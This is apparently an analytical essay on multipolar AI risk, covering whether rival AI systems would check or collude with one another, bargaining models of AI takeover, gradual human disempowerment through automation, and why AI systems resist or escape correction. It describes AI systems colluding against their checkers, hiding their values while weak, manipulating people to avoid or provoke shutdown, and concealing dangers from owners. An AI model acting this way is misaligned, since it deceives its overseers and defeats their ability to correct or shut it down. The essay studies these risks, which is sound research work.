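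Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect that AI systems much smarter than people can be made to check one another. If 20 of them could all do better by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, perhaps by predicting one another's reasoning. Drexler replies that nobody has made the assumptions behind this argument explicit. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. He also argues that very intelligent systems would realize that they faced critics unlike themselves and that a plot would be risky.

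Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how they would protect anyone from the stronger systems that somebody builds six months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to build the defences of his prepared world, so his answer depends on having enough time to build them.

Drexler's case is strongest for systems that answer one question at a time and remember nothing afterwards, and weaker for agents with long projects, memories and shared message channels. He is right that memory and communication are optional, but they make agents more useful, so customers will often want them.

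Having more systems may also help less than the table suggests. One reader of Drexler's argument pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because plotters can find enough allies more easily in a large one. If a theft needs any four willing AI systems, and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing, the chance that at least four out of five systems are willing is about 1 in 33,000. With 100 systems, the chance of at least four is 74%, although the willing ones would still have to find each other. Large numbers make collusion harder only if the plot needs most of the systems.

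### Barnett's contrast between striking and trading

The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts the takeover story even for AI systems whose values differ from ours. He accepts that they may hide their values while they are weak. But he expects many AI systems to trade, compromise and gain influence under laws descended from ours, rather than strike suddenly. People might become relatively powerless, but they would probably keep substantial legal rights and perhaps a lot of wealth.

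One of his reasons is that power is usually spread out. Wealth, military strength and business revenue are very unequal, but a single holder rarely has more than about 80% of any of them. He also expects AI systems to gradually get better at coordinating, so people would see power becoming concentrated and could respond. His other reason is that war is wasteful and risky, so even a system that could win might prefer a deal.

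A simple bargaining model shows how much this helps. Suppose an AI system and humanity are dividing 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units, and the AI system would have a 90% chance of winning the other 80. Fighting is therefore worth 72 units to the AI system and 8 to humanity. Both sides prefer peace to war if the AI system gets between 72 and 92 units and humanity gets the remaining 8 to 28. If the AI system were certain to win, humanity's share would be between 0 and 20. Because war destroys resources, both sides have a reason to settle, but their relative strength limits what the weaker side can get.

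Barnett's critics gave reasons why an AI system might fight anyway. If it expected people to solve alignment soon, it might have only a short time to win. And if winning would give it most of the energy in the solar system, the damage from a war on Earth would be negligible by comparison. Barnett replied that the first point treats all misaligned systems as one side, an assumption he disputes.

Barnett takes another of their objections more seriously. If AI systems could own property but not vote, and acquired over 95% of the world's capital within a few years, governments might be tempted to seize it, and the AI systems might act first to prevent that. Barnett proposes building institutions flexible enough to give new powers a fair deal. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and thought one might be significantly more likely in the very long run.

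### The Polarity Problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a world with one superintelligence to one with many in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of safety, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be more likely to survive in a world with many AI systems. They add that even unaligned systems might want people as allies, since small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. They hold this view only tentatively because people could also die in wars between AI systems.

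The argument assumes that a tenth of the systems would be enough to protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that there has to be a "critical mass" of aligned systems, but they don't say how large. Suppose there are 50 systems. The table gives the probability that enough of them are aligned, depending on how many aligned systems safety requires and how many different models there are. It assumes that copies of one model are either all aligned or all misaligned:

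| Aligned systems needed | 50 independent systems | Ten copies each of five models | 50 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 41% | 10% |
| 5 | 57% | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 41% | 10% |
| 15 | less than 0.01% | 8% | 10% |

In the thought experiment, independence makes the number of aligned systems more predictable, which helps only if a few are enough to protect everyone. If it takes ten or more, 50 independent systems will almost certainly include too few, and people would have a better chance with copies of a single model.

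The systems are also unlikely to be independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random mistakes on a question with four options would match only a third of the time. The pattern was strongest among the largest and most accurate models and held even between models from different companies.

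Models that make the same mistakes may have different goals, so this isn't direct evidence that they would all be aligned or all misaligned. But companies train models on similar data with similar methods, and a method that gives one model a bad goal may do the same to others. One reader of the polarity draft made a related objection, that a world with exactly one friendly system out of ten is unlikely. If alignment methods work at all, they may work for nearly every system.

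Shared mistakes also weaken checking directly. If the ten critics of the city's power grid all miss the same things, the chance that anyone reports the backdoor is 30%, not 97%. Worse, when they all miss it, the city would see ten approvals and might take them as strong evidence that the plan was safe.

### Whether several systems would survive

Rivals can check one another only if the first powerful system doesn't eliminate the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with three lengths of time: how far the second system lags behind the first, how long the first needs to attack, and how long the second needs to prepare a defence. The first system wins if its attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. For example, if the second system is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, it survives an attack that takes 30 days but not one that takes 6.

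They tentatively expect the attacker to have the advantage. If attacker and defender each find one of 100 security flaws at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender hasn't fixed the flaw the attacker found. The defender becomes safe only after finding most or all of the flaws, which takes a much larger investment.

In January 2026 the researcher Beren Millidge compared the same two outcomes, which he calls AI monotheism and AI polytheism, and leaned weakly towards expecting many systems. He points out that training a new model seems to take three to six months, so a company a few months ahead would complete few rounds of improvement before its rivals caught up. He compares the next stage to multiplayer strategy games, in which the largest empire grows fastest but the other players see this and unite against it.

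Millidge argues that with one dominant system, humanity's prospects would depend entirely on that system's goals. People would have one chance to set those goals, and afterwards they would keep their property only as long as the system allowed it. With many systems, people could learn from early failures. They could also tolerate some hostile systems, much as societies tolerate some criminals, if enough of the others were aligned and attack wasn't much easier than defence. But selection might gradually make even initially aligned systems less aligned.

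Millidge leaves open which world would be better for people. He also points out that many measures against a hostile takeover would also stop an aligned system from removing its hostile rivals. Such measures make a world of many systems more likely, whether or not that world is safer.

### Peace terms that leave people out

Even a stable balance between AI systems might not protect people. Millidge suggests that systems in a stalemate could agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. That would avoid war but might leave people with very little. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers AI systems that gradually adopt a shared utility function. It suggests that people may be able to negotiate for that function to reflect some of their values, but its author is "quite nervous" about how hard this is to analyse.

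People may also be left out of deals between AI systems. Yudkowsky argues that AI systems could cooperate by modelling how the others think, but that people can't model AI systems well enough to take part. He adds that if people could, they wouldn't need rival systems, because they could negotiate with a single one.

Whether AI systems would want people as allies depends on how much power people have left. In the earlier example, five AI systems hold 15% of the power each, people hold 25%, and winning takes more than half. A coalition needs four AI systems without people but only two with them, so people are valuable partners.

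If the human share falls to 10% and each AI system has 18%, any three AI systems can win with 54%, while humans and two AI systems have only 46%. Every coalition that wins with humans would also win without them, so no AI system needs them as allies, even though they still have a tenth of the power. In this example, this is true whenever the human share is below one sixth.

Balances of power in Europe have protected some weak countries and destroyed others. In 1839 Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality. Britain in particular didn't want a rival to control the Belgian coast. The arrangement lasted 75 years, until Germany invaded in 1914.

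Poland fared much worse. Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire alarmed Austria, and Prussia feared a wider war. In 1772 the three powers eased the tension by each taking part of Poland. After two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, no Polish state remained.

Poland's neighbors could divide it without any of them falling far behind the others, whereas Britain saw more danger in letting a rival gain ground in Belgium. AI systems could easily divide much of what people own, such as chips, land and power stations. People's ability to decide which AI systems keep running may be more like Belgium, because each AI system might prefer to leave that power with people than let a rival have it.

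### How far the conditions for checking hold in late 2026

AI systems are more likely to check one another, and to protect people by doing so, if they are really diverse, if they need something that people hold, and if someone can enforce rules between them.

Several companies sell competing models, but the best models tend to make the same mistakes, and a customer may run many copies of one model. To increase diversity, Gradient Institute recommends mixing base models, training methods and prompts, and adding checks that don't rely on language models, such as human review. This may make agents less consistent or efficient, so businesses have a reason not to do it. Gradient Institute also suggests treating unanimous agreement among agents in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign.

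People have much more control over what AI systems need. They own the data centres and power stations, pay for the computing and can switch systems off. An AI system trying to keep running would usually have to satisfy some people. This bargaining power could shrink as AI takes over more of the work people now do.

Rules are easiest to enforce inside a single company, which can monitor its agents and shut them down. Even there, a written rule may have little effect without penalties, as in the simulated two-firm markets. A company's controls can also fail, as OpenAI's did in July when they didn't keep its agents apart.

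Enforcement between companies is harder. Contracts and courts bind the owners of AI systems, not the systems, which can't own property or sign contracts in their own names. So the legal order Barnett imagines, in which AI systems have wealth to lose by breaking the law, doesn't exist yet. A fine can lead an owner to retrain or replace a system, but a system that escaped its owner would have nothing for a court to seize.

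## Loss of human influence without a takeover

People could lose control of the future through structural erosion, the piecemeal replacement of human work and judgment, even if no AI system or coalition ever tries to seize control. Rival AI systems would not protect against this, because there would be no attack for them to report or resist.

The argument for this conclusion has its own premises:

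1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
2. Competition penalizes anyone who keeps people in those roles.
3. Economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they depend on them.
4. As that dependence ends, people lose their means of steering these systems.
5. People don't restore their influence in time, and eventually they can't.

None of these premises requires an AI system that seeks power. Most of them are claims about economics and politics, so theorems about ideal agents can't settle them.

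### The production web

The researcher Andrew Critch told the best-known story of this kind in March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and advises managers on more profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to manage staff directly. Several vendors sell versions of it. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including chief executives.

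The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest and increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of these companies develops a version of the management software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software itself. Within a few years, most of these companies have no human workers, although they give those who leave very generous severance.

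At first, customers do extremely well, because goods and services become abundant and cheap. But the companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. The courts offer little help, because competition law mainly addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices.

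By the time people agree that the companies are working against their long-term interests, the factories are well defended and everyone relies on them for basic needs. Production then gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can't survive.

Critch also tells the story in other ways, and every version ends in human extinction. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then use looser rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, automated organizations that trade in a digital currency are arranging mines and factories within six months.

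### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may take the lead along the way, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

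In the production web, competition keeps the process going. If one company refuses to automate, others take its business, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI achieves little, much as correcting one of the ten farms' agents did little for the aquifer. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as give AI systems better goals. He adds that some agent-agnostic processes are beneficial. For example, companies might compete to offer better ways of regulating AI.

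The concept makes it possible to predict an outcome without knowing who will bring it about, and without treating the process as an agent. But Critch's stories can't show that the real economy would behave this way. He changes who automates first and how fast but keeps the competitive pressure and the ending, so he assumes the shared ending.

One reader, who otherwise greatly admired Critch's post, objected that nearly all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. Such friction could slow the process enough for people to intervene.

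Paul Christiano had described a similar danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his first scenario, AI makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, but not at achieving what they care about. A police force might get good at reducing reported crimes without making anyone safer. As such systems run more of society, human judgment has less effect on its direction. In his second scenario, some AI systems acquire a tendency to seek influence during training, and behave well while that helps them. A crisis then causes many of them to fail at once, and people can't regain control. Only the first scenario is purely a structural erosion of human influence, since the second ends in something like a takeover.

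### How institutions come to need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most developed version of the argument. It offers two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and cooperation to function, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. This second influence is easy to miss because people have had it in every society so far.

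About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Coffee shops sell what people like because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, wages stop being the main source of income. Businesses then have less reason to serve former workers and more reason to serve whoever receives the income, including AI-run businesses.

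Some effects could begin before AI can do the work. If a profession looks likely to disappear, students avoid it and employers stop paying for training. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

Governments also rely on taxpayers for money and on soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and had an automated army and police force could be in a similar position. It might still hold elections while officials relied on AI to draft and interpret laws.

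But a government can keep serving its citizens even when it doesn't depend on them economically. Norway has earned a lot from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy. Its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, though, so it is only a partial test.

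The third system that Kulveit and colleagues consider is culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually grew weaker too. If AI systems also create, select and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined its believers.

An early example of a cultural pattern spreading between AI models is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then get unrelated models to behave like Sydney. This is weak evidence that culture can spread without people, since human curiosity made Sydney famous, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

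### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another may only move the problem. For example, if the economy stops paying people, the government can redistribute income. But if most people then live on state benefits funded by AI companies, they depend on the government just when it no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a law against AI-made propaganda could protect culture, but it would also give officials more control over what their critics can publish.

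AI companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in ways that make it easier to replace more people. Tobacco companies spent their profits on this kind of influence for decades. People can use one social system to correct another, such as when governments regulate companies, but the same connections also let damage spread between systems.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment could look like prosperity to the people experiencing it. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the share of income that people receive fell from 100% to 5%, people would be five times as rich as before but would direct only a twentieth of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Food might become unaffordable even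 if entertainment were almost free.

Unlike the classic argument, this one doesn't require a coherent planner, a system with a decisive strategic advantage, or an AI system that deliberately resists correction. It doesn't require AI systems with bad goals either, since each may do what its user asked. It keeps the idea that a group's direction can differ from what its members want, and the claim that people will be unable to undo the result. Competition and selection replace instrumental convergence, moving resources towards AI-run organizations whether or not anyone seeks power.

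### The step at which owners lose

Christiano and other readers challenged Critch to say where exactly the production web goes wrong for the companies' owners. They argued that if an AI executive truly served its shareholders, it would warn them of the danger and spend company money on clean air and food for them rather than let them suffocate. If it hid the danger or carried on regardless, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the way to prevent the disaster would be to build AI systems that serve their owners better. Critch's story somewhat supports this diagnosis, because he says that the companies' true objectives are opaque results of training.

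The same objection applies to governments. A few countries control most of the AI industry, and their leaders don't want to die. Loyal AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and a few powerful governments might well agree to stop it.

Critch answered that loyalty is a matter of degree. A board may at first meet regularly to check that its AI executive is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to consult it less. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards can't arrange it.

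This is a plausible account of how oversight could decline with everyone's consent, but it doesn't explain how that decline would lead to extinction. An executive that knows its decisions will kill the board is no longer serving the board in any normal sense. Showing that owners could lose even with completely loyal AI would require a case in which companies, like the ten farms, all lose because each serves only its own owners.

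### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) provides such a case. In its model, *N* identical firms in one industry each choose what fraction α of their jobs to automate. A job costs *w* when a person does it and *c* when AI does it, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so the cost of integrating AI rises faster and faster as α grows. This cost is *k*α²/2 for each job a firm started with, where *k* measures the difficulty of integration.

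Workers are also customers. They spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover a fraction η of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

The firm that automates the job keeps the whole saving, but the fall in sales affects all the firms equally, so it bears only ℓ/*N*. It stops automating when the next job would no longer save enough to cover that loss and the cost of integration, which happens at

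α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*

Firms that decided together would count all the lost sales and automate only a share (*s* − ℓ) / *k* of their jobs. Both formulas hold when they give shares between 0 and 1. The gap between the two shares is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) / *k*, which grows with the number of firms, *N*.

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay. If the wage is $100, automating a job saves $70 and removes $35 of sales. Setting *k* at $100 gives these results, with both amounts averaged over all the original jobs:

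| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Firms' profit compared with no automation | Income that workers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 | $24.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 | $36.75 |
| 7 | 65% | +$1.63 | $45.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $49.00 |

A single firm stops automating at the most profitable point because it bears all the lost sales itself. In a very fragmented industry, firms automate twice as many jobs, so workers lose twice as much income, and the lost sales cancel out the firms' entire gain from automating.

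Owners can even end up worse off than before AI. Suppose AI costs $80 per job and there are no integration costs. Each of two firms saves $20 per job it automates and bears only $17.50 of the $35 in lost sales, so both automate everything. Each firm then loses $35 in sales for every $20 it saves, leaving it $15 per job worse off.

Foreseeing this doesn't help the firms, because a promise to hold back would need enforcement, as it did on the ten farms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change how much firms automate, since neither affects whether automating one more job is profitable. A tax on each automated job would work if it equalled the lost sales that fall on other firms. With seven firms, the tax would be six-sevenths of $35, or $30.

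The result depends on laid-off workers ending up with less income. If they moved into better-paid work, η would be above 1 and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect such moves to be rare, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. They also report that the problem remains when they relax the basic model's assumption that owners spend nothing on the industry's products.

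Another limitation is that the firms choose only once. If a few firms faced the same choice repeatedly, they might learn to hold back without an agreement, as the language-model agents in the two-firm market did when they stayed out of each other's products. This would be much harder with hundreds of firms.

The model is therefore at least a partial answer to the challenge about owners. Completely loyal agents can make all their owners poorer, because each agent ignores the harm it does to other firms. But the owners still control how many jobs they automate, and a legislature could still impose the tax. The externality helps explain why firms would replace more people than anyone wants, but it takes a further argument to show that people lose the power to change course.

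### Slow owners and people without property

Another reply to the challenge is that companies that look after their owners will lose to companies that reinvest everything, but this would happen slowly. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, while one group of people reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested, the group's share of the world's wealth falls by only about 31% while the economy grows 10,000-fold. People could therefore live very well for a long time without becoming unimportant.

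Human oversight could slow a company's growth much more than human consumption would. If waiting for people's approval cuts a company's growth from 10% a year to 5%, then in about 15 years it will halve in size relative to rivals still growing at 10%. Owners could respond by supervising less, as in Critch's example of the board. So there is a fairly strong case that competition would push owners to give up close control, but only a weak case that it would eliminate them. How much control they would have to give up depends on how cheaply other AI systems could supervise, and on whether people could trust those systems.

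The reply about lost bargaining power concerns a different group, the majority who own little. An AI system that is perfectly loyal to a company's shareholders has no duty to the company's former workers. Workers lose their income and the ability to strike as soon as the company no longer needs them. This part of the argument holds even if every AI system serves its owner.

Owners are safer, but their wealth depends on a state that protects property. If officials and AI companies no longer needed shareholders, they might tax or seize their property. That would be a political failure, and loyal AI advisers could help shareholders resist it. Structural erosion with loyal AI therefore seems more likely to leave a small group of people very powerful than to leave all humans powerless. Kulveit and colleagues recognize this concentration but worry that much of the power would pass to AI systems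 as well, because AI labour would be too fast and complex for people to oversee.

### How replacement could be sudden

AI can replace people suddenly even when nobody plans it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI agents sort themselves into competing firms. It distinguishes competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. More competent workers raise a firm's output at any size, while better coordination also lets the firm grow larger before extra members get in each other's way.

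In their worked example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

*m* = 1.75 / (1 − *y*) − 1

where *y* is the average coordination score in the firm. The human specialists in the example score 0.75, so the best size for their firms is six. A score of 0.9 gives a best size of about 17, and 0.95 gives 34. At 0.99 it is 174, and from 1 upwards there is no limit, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Small, steady improvements in coordination would therefore have modest effects for some time and then an enormous one.

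Below that threshold, people can keep their jobs even if AI is better than the average person at each task. In the example, coders who write badly and writers who code badly achieve far more together than either group could alone. Copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, so they gain less from working together. Companies may replace some members of mixed teams, but human employment then changes gradually.

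Above the threshold, large firms made up mostly of AI agents can outcompete human firms, and many people can lose their jobs at once. No one has to coordinate or intend this, since firms and workers only respond to wages and prices.

Imas and colleagues stress that these results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They think today's AI systems still coordinate poorly, and cite research in which teams of language-model agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. Nobody has established that real firms have a sharp threshold like the one in the example.

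A sudden change would give people less time to notice and respond. It could also make parts of the classic argument apply again. If one giant AI firm took over from hundreds of competitors, a directed team would replace a competitive population, and its orchestrator could plan for the whole. The firm would no longer automate beyond the point that maximizes its profits, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. But people would then depend heavily on that one firm's goals.

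### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that accounts of gradual decline leave out how people would react. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both describe feedback that worsens the decline but not feedback that slows it. In his view, they depict a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organize, protest and sometimes fight.

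Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect, not only to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and even a sound bank fails. Fear of advanced AI could similarly cause major conflict before the technology has replaced many people. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" to distinguish it from a sudden leap in the technology.

Kulveit and colleagues give a mechanism for the gradual scenarios. They explain why firms would replace workers, why governments would then need citizens less, and how each loss of influence could worsen the others. They also ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their wealth to shape policy and opinion. But they do not explain when opposition would succeed, and Jedlička is right that this matters a great deal.

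Automation can make it harder for people to oppose their loss of influence, partly because it removes the leverage they would use. If dockworkers handle every container at a port, a strike stops the port. If machines handle 90% of the containers, a strike delays only a tenth of the traffic, and the owners can wait much longer before they negotiate. People without jobs can still vote, so elections may remain effective for longer than strikes. But a government that restricts automation risks falling behind countries that don't, as in Critch's story about regulation.

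Opposition is therefore much more likely to work early. Jedlička's point about expectations is encouraging because it suggests that people may act while employers and governments still need them. But they might act too late if AI firms suddenly replaced human ones, or they might make things worse. For example, a government that fears a rival country's AI could automate its army faster. His critique is a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly, but it doesn't show that people would keep that influence.

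### When a loss of influence is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines "permanent human disempowerment" as humanity permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. Delegating decisions does not by itself meet this definition, because people often delegate without losing power permanently. Humanity could be disempowered in this sense while people remain alive and even prosperous.

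Suppose a city lets an AI system plan its bus routes. The city has given up some day-to-day influence, but can recover it if the council has the authority to overrule the system and is willing and able to act, and if the city still has people who can plan routes. If the planners have retired and nobody has trained successors, the council may keep its legal authority but be unable to use it. This kind of dependence can make an AI system very hard to remove, but the loss needn't be permanent, because the city could train new planners.

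Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to permanent disempowerment into steps: people transfer important decisions to AI, their meaningful influence declines, they lose the realistic means of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step needs its own evidence. The AI Layoff Trap supports only the claim that firms may replace too many workers, which precedes most of these steps. Critch's story ends in permanent disempowerment, but largely because Critch stipulates that people find out too late.

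Kulveit and colleagues give a better reason to expect the loss of influence to be permanent. To regain economic and political power, people would need the power they had already lost. People whose work nobody needs, for example, can't make it valuable again by going on strike. This would make recovery harder, but not necessarily impossible. People might keep property, courts and elections after losing most of their jobs, and AI systems that stayed loyal to them could help them use these.

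Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting the problem early by measuring AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. These figures would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could reverse it. A ministry or company could test that more directly by taking back a function it had given to AI, running it with people for a while, and recording the cost and what went wrong.

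## Resistance to correction through dependence and entrenchment

In the classic argument, people can't correct a misaligned AI system because it stops them, which it could do by deceiving them, copying itself elsewhere or disabling its off switch. But a group of AI systems can be just as hard to correct even if every member would shut down on request, because people may depend on the group too much to shut it down. This obstacle can arise without any goal or plan, so it can occur in groups that the classic premise doesn't describe.

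### Why a system with a goal resists change

The classic premise rests on goal-content integrity, an agent's reason to stop people from rewriting its goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that an AI system has this reason even if it understands that its developers meant to give it a different goal.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) calls a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates or helps people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. The fourth condition matters most for groups of AI systems, because an orchestrating agent isn't corrigible if it shuts down on request but leaves behind helpers that won't shut down.

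Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make a system obey a shutdown button. An obvious idea is to reward the system for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is in setting the two rewards. Suppose finishing the work is worth 10, and people have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The system could talk them out of it, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either would distract it from its work, which would then be worth only 9. Its expected utility is:

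| Reward for shutting down | Leaves people alone | Talks them out of it | Alarms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the system manipulates people to stay on, and if it is too high, the system provokes them into pressing the shutdown button, perhaps by deliberately doing harm. If the reward is exactly 10, the system has no reason to influence them either way, but it also gains nothing by keeping the button working. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their conditions.

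In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown an AI system's only final goal. They argue that this would avoid some of the dangerous effects of instrumental convergence and help people notice dangerous capabilities. They also argue that they can answer the worry, listed in the bottom row of the table, that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down.

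### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) finds that a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is trying to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide.

Suppose the robot is considering selling a family's old furniture. It estimates a 60% chance that the sale would benefit the family by 10 and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 10. Selling at once has an expected value of 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the family to decide, and they know what they want, they will allow a good sale and block a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the decision to them because it can learn from their choice whether the sale is good.

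Real people make mistakes. If the family chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which beats selling at once only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the sale is good, the limit falls to 5%. A robot that is certain can learn nothing from the family and can only lose from their errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a version in which the person first communicates a preference. If people are fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If they aren't, it might leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

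All these proposals address a system's own incentives. They carry over fairly well to a directed team, whose orchestrator may have a reason to resist correction. In a competitive population, the obstacles to correction may come mostly from the people and companies that use the systems.

### Four ways a system becomes hard to remove

People can lose the skills they would need to manage without a system. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when GPS had made the method seem unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. The navy could recover the skill because other navigators could still teach it.

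*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how recovery could become much harder. Governments keep moving their experts to the latest crisis, so specialists in long-term problems leave. Once human skill falls below some threshold, rebuilding it competes for money with the next emergency and with the AI systems that now do the work. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures depend on assumed equations, not measurements of lost skill.

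Systems can also depend on one another, so that stopping one stops others. In June 2025, a routine update to OpenAI's servers cut many of them off from the network. OpenAI later reported that, at the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25% of requests from software other companies had built on its models. BTW Media reported that a single incident in July 2026 affected 12 components of OpenAI's service for developers, as well as two components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, its coding tool.

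These were accidents, so customers could expect to get the service back. If OpenAI withdrew a model permanently, every business that had built on it, including those it had never harmed, would need to find and test a replacement.

People and firms that gain from a system may defend it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, although the model itself had done nothing to bring this about. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the protests only delayed its removal. Firms whose revenue depends on a system could delay a removal for longer, since they can lobby and sue.

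Finally, when one developer stops, competitors may take its place. A court order led the music-sharing service Napster to shut down in 2001, and many of its users moved to rivals such as Kazaa. Napster had kept its index of files on its own servers, which made it easy to stop. Kazaa spread its index over users' computers, so there was no single machine to switch off. Removing the member that is easiest to correct can therefore leave a population that is harder to correct.

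### The cost of withdrawal

Suppose people withdraw a system only if they expect keeping it to do more harm than withdrawing it. A council uses an AI system to assess benefit claims and learns that it can expect 10 units of harm from the system's errors. If the council learns this in the first year, withdrawal does 2 units of harm, so it goes back to its old method.

If the council learns the same thing five years later, withdrawal costs 50: 2 for switching, as before, 18 for hiring and training assessors, 20 for repairing other services that use the system's output, and 10 for a legal fight with the vendor. The council keeps the system, even though neither the system nor the harm has changed.

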